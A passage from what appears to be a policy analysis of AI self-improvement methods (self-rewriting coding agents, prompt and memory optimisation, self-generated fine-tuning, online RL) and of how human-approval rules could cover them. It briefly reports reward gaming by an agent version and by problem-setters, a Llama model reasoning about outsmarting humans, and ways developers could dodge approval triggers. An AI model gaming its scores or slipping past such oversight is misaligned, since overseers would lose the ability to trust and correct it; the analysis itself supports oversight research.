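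Some of the hyperagents' changes made later changes easier, such as adding a record of scores across versions and a memory of which ideas had worked. To test whether this helped on a new task, the researchers had meta agents that had developed on other tasks build graders for olympiad mathematics solutions. In 50 rounds, without changing themselves further, these meta agents produced graders with a median accuracy of 63%, compared with 0% for the original meta agent.

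Earlier experience probably helped the hyperagents improve sooner without raising the level they could eventually reach. In a longer test of 200 rounds, where hyperagents could keep rewriting themselves, those with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, not a significant difference. Progress also levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not yet establish "unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

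Two other systems differ mainly in how they test a change. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes AIDE², which rewrites the code of an agent that does AI research. In one eight-day autonomous run, it found seven successive improvements, accepting each only after the agent did better on data it had never seen. This guards against the kind of overfitting that appeared on Polyglot. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) instead let the evaluators evolve along with the agents. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) reports that the team stresses that the work is preliminary.

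### Whether the gains last on stronger models

The evidence is mixed on whether a scaffold stays useful when the model changes. If each new model made the old scaffold worthless, an approval rule could mostly ignore scaffolds and wait for the next model. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 19% on SWE-bench in their starting agent and 59.5% in their best SWE-bench agent. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23% to 33%. But on Polyglot, the best agent added only about one point with either Claude model.

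Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 40 points, more than the model that the loop had used. This may be due as much to weaknesses in the starting agent as to strengths in the finished one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the starting agent, probably because the crude file editor limited it. The same may be true of a more recent result. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a scaffold that had evolved with Qwen, and its SWE-bench score rose from 45% to 75%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had scored well below the much smaller Qwen model in the starting scaffold, which suggests that the starting scaffold suited it badly.

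*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) found that mid-strength models gained most from a self-written scaffold, while weak models often failed to load the new material. Zhang, Hu and colleagues accept that stronger models can manage with simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, which fits METR's finding that Claude Code and Codex did no better than simple scaffolds. They expect external memory, advanced tools and parallel work to stay useful on harder tasks.

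A model may not need to be very capable to write useful updates. In the same comparison, updates from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, helped as much as those from Claude Opus 4.6. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) reports a similar result for an open model with 20 billion parameters. A rule that applied only to the most capable models could therefore miss the models that write the updates.

### Whether the agent improved "itself"

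The experiment changed no model weights, so a rule limited to new weights would not have applied, and neither would a threshold on training computation. The rise from 20% to 50% would clearly count under the broad reading, which covers any lasting gain in capability.

A rule on *self*-improvement would also have to define the "self". *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) proposes that a change is self-modification only if the search for changes happens inside the system's boundary. The Darwin Gödel Machine as a whole passes this test, but the coding agent alone probably doesn't, because a separate program chose the parents and o1 decided what to improve. A developer could exploit this by moving the search into another program and saying that the agent no longer modifies itself.

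In the run where the starting agent wrote all the changes, one fixed agent improved other agents rather than itself, and the score still reached 39%. It would be strange to require approval for the run that reached 50% but not for this one. Clymer and colleagues refer to a system improving "itself or other AI systems", which covers both runs.

### Approving the loop or approving each change

People approved the experiment before it began, and the researchers monitored the agents' scores and code while it ran, but nobody had to approve a change before the loop adopted it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues write that the system evaluated its proposed modifications "without any human intervention". The experiment satisfied the approval part of the Beijing rule if approving the loop counts as approving every change it made, but if each change needed its own approval, the experiment broke the rule dozens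 of times.

One approval was arguably enough. The task was narrow, and the agent could edit only its own Python code. It ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect. Each run had a strict time limit, and the loop would end after 80 rounds. Every version had a score and a record of its ancestors, so people could trace a bad change and go back to an earlier version. The researchers found no sign of harmful behaviour. Medical regulators already approve some software changes in advance under comparable limits.

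But whoever approved the loop could not have known which changes it would produce or how capable the final agent would be. They relied on the score to keep the changes useful, and a score can rise without the agent becoming more useful. The researchers gave o1 the benchmark's private tests to help it diagnose failures, which could have led it to suggest improvements that fitted those tests and little else. They looked through the logs and found no evidence of this. In a separate experiment with a different goal, however, one version gamed its score without solving the underlying problem.

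The benchmarks measured programming ability, so even with accurate scores, a change that made the agent less secure could have passed as long as the agent solved more tasks. A higher average can also hide new failures. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, point out that an agent can get better at tasks it used to fail but start failing some it used to pass. They propose checking for this before anyone adopts the new scaffold.

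A small team could have reviewed every change before approving it, although the loop would have had to pause overnight. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced eighty new versions in two weeks, fewer than six a day, and AIDE² accepted fewer than one a day. The changes are also much easier to read than new weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes changes to a scaffold as persistent and open to inspection from outside.

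The team could not have told from reading the code how much each change would help, though. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that different implementations of the same editing tool led to very different scores. A reviewer could check the code for dangerous commands, but would need the test results to learn how a change affected capability.

In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents. A rule that required human approval only when the score rose would not have applied to the changes that produced them.

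It seems more useful to approve the loop once, with its limits, and then require a separate approval before any version leaves the sandbox. By then the reviewer has a finished program, its test results and a list of everything that changed. Liu and colleagues similarly ask for a fresh review before anyone uses a self-modifying agent beyond sandboxed coding. The sandbox boundary matters because other people can run the published code under weaker limits. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn on the project's code page that code written by the models "may still behave destructively".

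This arrangement works only if the agent starts in a sandbox and leaves it later. If an agent rewrites its scaffold while already working on a company's files, each change takes effect immediately, and there is no later point at which to review it.

Whether approving the loop once is enough also depends on what stays fixed afterwards. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the prompt for proposing improvements stayed the same, so the approver could at least read it. A hyperagent can rewrite its procedure for making improvements, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not let it change the evaluator or the test tasks, partly to prevent gaming. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the evaluators change too. A change to the evaluator should probably need separate approval, because someone who approved the loop on the basis of its tests could later find it using different ones.

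## Agents that edit their own instructions and memory

Besides rewriting code, an agent can change its own scaffold by editing the plain text it reads before each task, such as its instructions or its notes from earlier work. Researchers have measured large gains from both, and some products already let agents update their notes without asking for approval.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated what a prompt engineer does by hand. Their method (the name is short for Genetic-Pareto) never touches the model's weights. It repeats four steps until it has used up a fixed number of attempts:

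1. A program picks one version of the system's prompts from a pool. At first the pool holds only the original.
2. The system tries a few training tasks with those prompts. The program records the reasoning, the tool calls, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
3. A model reads the record, works out in words what went wrong, and rewrites one of the prompts.
4. The system tries the same tasks again. If its score rises, the new version joins the pool, and the program tests it on a separate set of examples.

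GEPA returns the version with the best average on that separate set. It turned one of the original prompts, a single line asking for a search query, into long instructions for finding what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search returned the population of a small parish but the question concerned the wider region, the next query should name the region.

In step 1, the program doesn't simply pick the version with the best average. It looks at each example separately and finds which versions did best on it. After dropping versions that another version beats across the board, it picks version *k* with probability

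$$P(k) = \frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j}$$

where *f* is the number of examples on which a version has the top score. Suppose version A solves examples 1, 2 and 3, and version B solves only example 4. B has a much worse average, but the program still picks it a quarter of the time, because B may contain a lesson that A lacks. On four tasks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best version.

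### Whether prompts can replace training

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt relative to the average of several attempts at the same problem. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

| Task | Original prompts | GRPO (new weights) | GEPA (new prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several searches (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
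| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Delegating work without leaking private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME-2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA outperformed GRPO on every task except AIME. It also needed only 1,839 to 7,051 attempts per task, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. The often-quoted figure of 35 times fewer comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimiser that also chooses worked examples, averaged 47.8.

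GEPA raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts it had evolved on Qwen added 9 points when used unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini.

These results don't show that text can replace training in general. GRPO projects sometimes use hundreds of thousands of attempts, so 24,000 was a fairly short run. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), which Agrawal co-wrote, states that prompt changes alone typically can't match the gains from updating weights. Its best results came from alternating between rewriting the prompts with GEPA and updating the weights for a few steps with reinforcement learning. Based on the learning curves, the paper estimates that the combined method would level off at 25.0% on a hard version of HoVer, compared with 17.3% for reinforcement learning alone. On a task that involved predicting the output of code, the estimates were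 47.4% and 43.0%.

With the combined method, the model's outputs also drifted up to 70% less from the original model's at the same score, because the prompts held part of what the system had learned. If the need for approval depended on how far retraining moved the model, the combined system would require less of it, even though that system performed better.

GEPA doesn't always help. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used it to look for an instruction that would make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions about as often as people do. After roughly 8,000 scored responses, GEPA had found nothing better than the original instruction. In a test on a DeepSeek model, *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found that GEPA raised the score on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, from 85.2% to 90.8%. Part of this gain came from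 telling the model which answer format the benchmark expected, which hardly makes it better at mathematics.

### A playbook of lessons

GEPA produces a finished prompt, but an agent can also keep collecting lessons as it works. Having a model rewrite all the notes after each task, the obvious method, can make the agent less accurate. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine) reports a case in which the notes had reached 18,282 tokens after 60 steps, with accuracy at 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

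The ACE system updates its playbook of notes entry by entry and never rewrites the whole playbook. A Generator attempts the task and marks which existing notes helped or misled it. A Reflector reads the attempt and draws lessons, which a Curator turns into short entries. An ordinary program then adds the entries to the playbook and removes near-duplicates. Each entry includes counts of how often it has helped and done harm.

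DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles, so the lessons didn't come from a stronger model. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. GEPA reached 46.4%, and putting solved examples in the prompt reached 46.0%. ACE needed 357 attempts, compared with 1,434 for GEPA. On two financial benchmarks, ACE raised the average from 69.1% to 81.9%, while GEPA reached 72.5%.

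In those runs, the Reflector had access to the correct answers to the training tasks. Without those answers, ACE still reached 57.2% on AppWorld, because the agent got feedback on whether its code had run. Financial labelling gives no such feedback. When ACE learned during the test without correct answers, its accuracy on one of the financial benchmarks fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading lessons can pollute the playbook when feedback is poor.

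### From 10% to 99% on one puzzle

ACE builds on *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), which produced one of the largest reported gains from memory. It provided a page of notes that models could revise with each new question, without an answer key. One of the tests was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, as in 8 × (7 + 7 − 11).

OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 such puzzles on its own and 99% with the notes. Early in the run with notes, it wrote a short Python program that tries every combination, saved it, and used it from then on. With the same instructions and access to Python but empty notes, it solved only 19%. So the model could already write the program, but it rarely did so without notes.

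The Game of 24 suited the method very well because every puzzle has the same structure, so one program solves them all, and anyone can check an answer with simple arithmetic. On varied engineering questions, GPT-4o did slightly worse with notes than without. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved only from 12% to 14% on the Game of 24 because it kept doing the arithmetic by hand and never saved a general method. The gain from a memory feature, 2 points in one case and 89 in another, can therefore depend on what the model writes down.

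### Skill files in 2026

Much of the work in 2026 has concerned skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs them. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), done mostly at Microsoft, probably has the strongest result. A separate model reads a batch of the agent's successes and failures and proposes a limited number of additions, deletions and replacements to one skill file. The program keeps the new file only if it improves the agent's score on tasks that the editing model did not learn from.

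With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the finished files raised the average score over six benchmarks by 23.5 points. The score rose from 41.8% to 80.7% on spreadsheet tasks and from 33.1% to 72.1% on questions about office documents. The files were at most about 2,000 tokens long and had gone through one to four accepted edits. Skills written by people added about 15 points on the same benchmarks, nearly 9 fewer than the automatic search. Both gains look large partly because GPT-5.5 started with low scores. The older GPT-5.4 scored 50.0% on the office questions without any skill, which suggests that GPT-5.5 was making some avoidable mistake that a few lines of text could fix.

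Skills work much less well when nobody tests them. In *SkillsBench* (2026), agents wrote skills for a task before anyone had attempted it, and fresh agents using those skills scored 8 to 12 points lower than agents with no skills. Skills prepared by people added 18 to 25 points. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no significant gain across 56 tasks, and in *FinSkillBench* (2026), agents loaded their own skills nearly every time but rarely became more accurate. SkillOpt and GEPA seem to work more because each edit has to pass a test than because the model is good at writing advice.

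Some systems also improve how they take notes. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) searches for better ways of writing notes, and ACE needed 4.8 times as many attempts. *SkillOS* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small model that manages the skills of a larger agent, whose own weights stay the same. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, this training raised the score of an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9.5 points. A rule on new weights would apply to the small model but not to the agent whose performance improved.

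### Memory in Anthropic's products

Companies' own documents show that agents in ordinary use already edit their own instructions or memory. In the simplest case, Claude Code, Claude decides what to add to its notes, and nobody has to approve a note before it takes effect.

Anthropic also sells Managed Agents, which developers use to build their own products. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, these agents keep their memories as files too, but several agents can share a store, and a store can cover a whole organisation. What one agent learns can therefore reach agents that work for other people. The developer sets what each agent can access, and an audit log records activity.

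In May 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes through past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and updates the memories. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) presents it as a way to "build self-improving agents". Developers can let the updates take effect automatically or review them first. Human approval is therefore optional, and it comes from the developer, who may never have met the users whose sessions the updates are based on.

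### Where a rule could draw the line

An agent might save one note that records a user's time zone and another that holds a program like GPT-4o's, which solves a whole class of problems the agent used to fail. Each time, the agent adds a few lines to a file and its memory goes from $m_t$ to $m_{t+1}$, so any rule has to distinguish the two notes by something other than the operation.

Requiring a human to approve every note would be impractical. If a company runs 1,000 agents and each saves 20 notes a day, reviewing one day's notes at 30 seconds each takes 167 hours, which is full-time work for about 21 people. Reviewers working that fast would probably approve nearly everything. The company can't review just one agent either, because the agents start out the same but each learns from its own user, and after a month all 1,000 are different.

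Asking whether a change lasts, as Ren and colleagues do when they define self-improvement, would not separate the time zone from the program, because both last. A company could instead wipe all notes every night, which would stop small gains from building up over months. This would do little about a single good idea, since GPT-4o found its program within the first few of 100 puzzles.

Separating facts, such as a time zone, from procedures, such as a puzzle solver, looks more promising, but many useful notes are neither or both. The answer formats that helped on MATH-500 are facts about a benchmark. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) cites research that traces the gains from revised skills to newly specified commands and file paths, which are also closer to facts than to methods. A rule could instead cover only notes that contain runnable code, which a program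 can detect. It would catch GPT-4o's solver but miss skill files written in ordinary prose, which can add more than 20 points.

The rule could also apply only when a change produces a measured gain. This comes closest to what the red line's proposers were worried about. It would also add little work for systems like GEPA and SkillOpt, which already score each edit before keeping it. Reviewers would need those scores, because reading the text isn't enough to judge an edit's effect. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find instructions that made a model worse. It added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a correct prompt, and GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. Few reviewers would have predicted that drop, and they would probably be no better at spotting a large gain.

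Agents' ordinary notes aren't scored, though, and a rule that applies only to measured gains gives companies a reason not to measure. A regulator could require periodic tests. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how such tests might work. They froze agents' notes at several points during a series of simulated trading tasks and tested each version on tasks the agent had not learned from.

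The results suggest that a single test would not be enough. On similar tasks, six of the eight note-keeping methods did better than an agent without notes, but only three of those six still did when conditions shifted. Most of the losses of earlier abilities occurred in a minority of the learning histories. If large gains are just as uneven, a company that tests a handful of its 1,000 agents could easily miss the few that improved greatly.

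The most practical rule is probably to let agents keep private notes freely and require human approval only when a note moves into a store that other people's agents read. Far fewer notes would need review, and each could come with test results. Anthropic's access settings already mark this boundary, and the review option in dreaming lets a person review changes at roughly the right point.

The weakness is that a skill file is short and easy to copy. Yang and colleagues moved a spreadsheet skill from OpenAI's Codex to Claude Code, where it added 59.7 points. A user who develops a powerful skill in private can post it online, and thousands of people can install it without it passing through a company's shared store. The main concern can also be a single user who shares nothing. The group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 didn't need to share its scaffold, and wouldn't have needed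 to share its notes either.

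## Models fine-tuned on data they generated themselves

An agent can save what it has learned in a note, or put it into its weights by training on it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes the text for its own fine-tuning and learns which kinds of text work best.

### The two loops of SEAL

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and SQuAD, a collection of encyclopedia passages with questions and answers. The model could understand the passages when they were in its prompt, but without them it answered only about a third of the questions correctly.

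In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and lists what follows from it. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the list, and the copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If *C* stands for the passage and *E* for the text that the model writes, training changes the copy's weights from θ to

$$\theta' = \text{SFT}(\theta, E), \qquad E \sim \text{LM}_\theta(\cdot \mid C)$$

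where SFT (supervised fine-tuning) makes the model more likely to produce the text it trains on.

The outer loop teaches the model to write better lists. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five lists. The program trained three copies of the model on each list, to reduce the effect of chance, and kept the list whose copies answered best. It then fine-tuned the original model on the 50 winning lists. The researchers ran two rounds of this process.

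People still supplied the test questions, fixed the fine-tuning settings, and designed the template that the model filled in. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) tried to relax the limit that the template imposed.

| Training text | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
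| Passage and the model's own list, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own list, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The usual summary of SEAL is that it raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%. Nearly half of that gain came from having the model write any list at all, and the outer loop added the other 7.3 points. Training on SEAL's text beat training on text from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, by about seven questions out of 974 in the first column and by more in the second. Asking for longer lists also raised accuracy, so part of the benefit probably comes from having more text to train on.

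In a second experiment, a smaller model chose training settings instead of writing text. The tasks were grid puzzles from the ARC benchmark, each with a few solved examples. The model decided whether to add altered copies of the examples, such as rotated or flipped versions, how fast to learn and how many times to go through the data. After practising on 11 puzzles, it made 40 choices of settings for eight others, and 72.5% of them led to a correct answer. The figure was 20% before this practice and zero with no fine-tuning. But the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings known to people, so the result measures how well it chose settings and is weak evidence of how well it solves puzzles in general.

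SEAL is slow for its size because it has to fine-tune and test a model to judge each piece of text, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round of 750 such evaluations took about six hours on two Nvidia data-centre chips. Even if the chips had run at full speed, two rounds would have used less than 10²⁰ FLOP, or a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

A rule requiring approval for new weights would cover SEAL, but approving every update would be as impractical as approving every note an agent saves. The program also discards nearly every updated copy soon after making it, so the rule would have to apply only to versions that the developer keeps.

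Even then, a reviewer who tested each update only on the passage it came from could approve a series of apparent improvements and end up with a worse model. When SEAL took in eight passages in a row, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 100 passages in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*. After all 100, a model updated with SEAL's procedure answered 1.3% of the questions about earlier passages, compared with 28.2% for a model that had not been updated. With their own method, which penalises forgetting and lets the model choose which of its layers to update, the model answered 35.4% of the questions about each new passage right after the update. After all 100 updates, it answered 20.5% of those about earlier passages, still below the 28.2% for the model that had not been updated.

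### Whether an adapter is a new model

SEAL fine-tunes through an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that a program adds to a model's weights. In LoRA, the method that SEAL uses, the adapter for a block of weights *W* consists of two thin blocks, *A* and *B*, and the model computes with

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. SEAL uses a thickness, or "rank", of 32 for single passages. At that rank, *A* and *B* together contain 256,000 numbers, 1.6% as many as *W*. Training changes only *A* and *B*, so a developer can keep them in a separate file and leave the base model's file unchanged.

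A company that fine-tunes only an adapter could truthfully say that its base model had not changed. Deleting the adapter restores the old behaviour exactly, whereas most retraining can be undone only if someone has kept the old weights. A business might keep thousands of adapters, one for each customer, and few people would call those thousands of new models.

But the model's answers depend on *W′*, the sum of the base weights and the adapter, and a program can compute that sum once and save it as an ordinary model file. Wang and colleagues merged each adapter into the running model this way before making the next update. The merged file behaves like the base and adapter together, so it makes more sense to count an adapter as new weights. If a rule covered only one of these arrangements, developers could avoid approval by using the other.

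It is less clear whether every adapter should require approval. A SEAL adapter for a single passage mostly holds information that a user could have pasted into the prompt. The narrow reading of the red line would cover that adapter but not a skill file that raises an agent's scores by more than 20 points. The European Union's test, which compares the compute used for a modification with the compute used for the original training, would exempt nearly all adapters, regardless of what they contain.

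### Models that set their own problems

Unlike SEAL, which depends on a supply of passages and questions, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had the model write its own programming problems, with a Python interpreter as the only outside check.

Each problem is built from a program, an input and an output. The model writes the program and the input, and the interpreter runs the program on the input to get the output. A problem enters the training pool only if the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky software packages, and gives the same output twice. The model then has to work out a missing part by predicting the output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or writing a program that fits several examples.

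The model earns a reward for solving a problem and another for setting a good one. If *s* is the share of its attempts that succeed, the reward for setting the problem is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one that it always or never solves earns nothing.

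The process started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. With Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, the average score on outside benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had trained only on programming problems. The overall score was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on problems people had selected. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. These figures are probably slightly inflated, because *GASP* (2026) reports that the researchers ran 350 training steps and then picked the version with the best benchmark results.

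As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, getting better at making improvements contributed little. On the plain Qwen2.5-7B model, full training raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. Training the model only to solve problems, and not to set them, still raised it to 45.4.

Nobody reviewed the problems the model generated before it trained on them. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a Llama model trained this way wrote in its reasoning that it aimed to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and they conclude that the method still needs oversight.

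### How long the gains last

In principle such a loop can run forever, but in 2026 researchers found that many stall within a few rounds. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. R-Zero is a similar system that treats the most common of several answers as correct. Its accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9.

They think the loop runs out of new material. To measure this, they fit a small language model to the previous round's data, $D_{t-1}$, and see how much worse it predicts the new data, $D_t$:

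$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1})$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the small model's average prediction error. A value near zero means the new round contains little that was not in the last one. In the R-Zero run, the error reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a loop where the model learned from its own checked answers. The model gained 49 test items and lost 7 in the first round, then gained 83 and lost 8 in the second. In the third it gained 59 and lost 50, a net gain that could easily be chance. When the researchers repeated the basic design from four fresh starts, only one model improved in all three rounds. Their main method did better, roughly doubling a small model's accuracy on a fresh exam.

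Other loops fail because the problem-setter finds an easy way to earn its reward. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) trained models to write proofs of mathematical statements that a proof checker could verify. The setter drifted towards long, convoluted statements, over 80% of which ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". These statements were hard enough to earn a reward, but the solver learned little from them. In *G-Zero* (2026), the answers had become so short by the third round that a quality filter rejected all 1,994 candidate pairs.

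Better designs keep improving for more rounds. Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scored each new problem for clarity and for relevance to a problem the solver had not yet solved. The loop then kept improving for 200 rounds, and a 7-billion-parameter model solved more of the 3,323 target problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. Their fitted curve still levels off at about 67% of the problems. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) also trained the model that judges the answers, and found gains through at least ten rounds, whereas earlier methods declined after two. So a stall after three or four rounds seems to be a fault of particular designs, though people had to find each fix.

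The kind of gain may also change during training. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model. The share of problems the model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts rose at first and then levelled off, while its success rate on a single attempt kept rising. Later training mostly made the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. An approval rule should count greater reliability as an improvement, since an agent that nearly always succeeds at a cyberattack is far more dangerous than one that succeeds once in a thousand tries.

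### "Self-generated data" as a trigger

A rule could require approval whenever a model trains on data it generated itself. That would cover SEAL, Absolute Zero, and almost every current model from a leading developer.

Epoch AI reports that frontier models increasingly train on text from other models. An extreme case is Microsoft's phi-4, where generating such text took about a quarter of the computation budget for the main training run. Kimi K2's developers had models create whole practice environments, including the tasks, tools and marking schemes. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models to imitate a larger one. Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection that developers may run out of public human-written text by 2028, so the practice will probably spread.

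Ordinary reinforcement learning arguably counts as fine-tuning on self-generated data too, since the model trains on its own attempts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition this way. If the approval trigger covers reinforcement learning, it covers essentially all reasoning models.

A trigger limited to text from the model itself or an earlier version of it would not cover phi-4, because OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote phi-4's data. Other developers could avoid the trigger just as easily by using someone else's model. SEAL's results suggest that this limit would be a poor choice, because when the model was trained on one passage at a time, GPT-4.1's text worked almost as well as the model's own.

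Outsiders would also have trouble checking who wrote the training data. A California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish summaries of their training data since January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted material, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), but PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first summaries as broad and general, with no details of particular datasets. The law, as reproduced in ETO's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, defines synthetic data as artificial data that developers create from "seed data" and that shares some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. This definition may not cover Absolute Zero, whose only seed was one trivial program.

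### Data that nobody reviewed

Taken literally, "data chosen without human review" covers any large model, even one trained only on human writing, although the phrase sounds closer to what the red line is about. Developers gather far more text than their staff could read, and they leave much of the filtering to programs and, increasingly, to other models.

It is also unclear what would count as review. Bailey and colleagues read generated problems during a long trial run and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. In the main run, they left the judging to the Guide. By the time their small model overtook the large one, the run had produced 6.3 million outputs, far more than a research team could read. But if checking a sample is enough, any developer could satisfy the rule in a few hours.

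An automatic filter can matter more than a human reader. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran a loop like Absolute Zero's with and without a filter that checks that each program runs and gives the same output twice. The original model predicted a program's output correctly about 14% of the time. With the filter, accuracy rose to 67–71%, even when the model was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1%, even when the reward used the interpreter's answers.

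The researchers then let a small share of the faulty problems through. At 5%, the gap between the model's reward and its true accuracy on the training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but test scores held up until the share was much larger. A reviewer who checked only test scores would have noticed the trouble late, and one who read a few dozen problems might have missed it.

Neither phrase works well as a trigger, and a rule on new weights covers all these systems without them. The origin of the data is more useful for setting the terms of an approval. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a person could approve the loop once, in this case for a specific filter, a specific method of checking answers and a limit of, say, five rounds. Many of the loops researchers have tested would stop improving before reaching the limit. Those still improving after five rounds most deserve a second look, and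 they would need a new approval to continue.

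## Models whose weights are updated while people use them

The SEAL and Absolute Zero loops ran in laboratories on models not yet in use. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has run a similar loop on a product in daily use, scoring the model by customers' reactions. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, according to Cursor (2026), and the editor became Grok Build in November, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

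### How Cursor trains on live use

Cursor started with Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it; the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. By September 2025 the model behind Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, which gave Cursor a large record of which suggestions people wanted. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how they turned that record into a reward for reinforcement learning.

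In their simplified example, Tab should make a suggestion only if the chance *p* that the user accepts it is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. The expected reward for making a suggestion is then

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward keeps quiet the rest of the time. (Cursor's real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion, among other things.)

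The calculation behind each update is valid only for suggestions that came from the current weights. After an update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version to users and collect enough new data before it can update the weights again. In 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about 1% more suggestions than before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful to programmers but only arguably a gain in capability.

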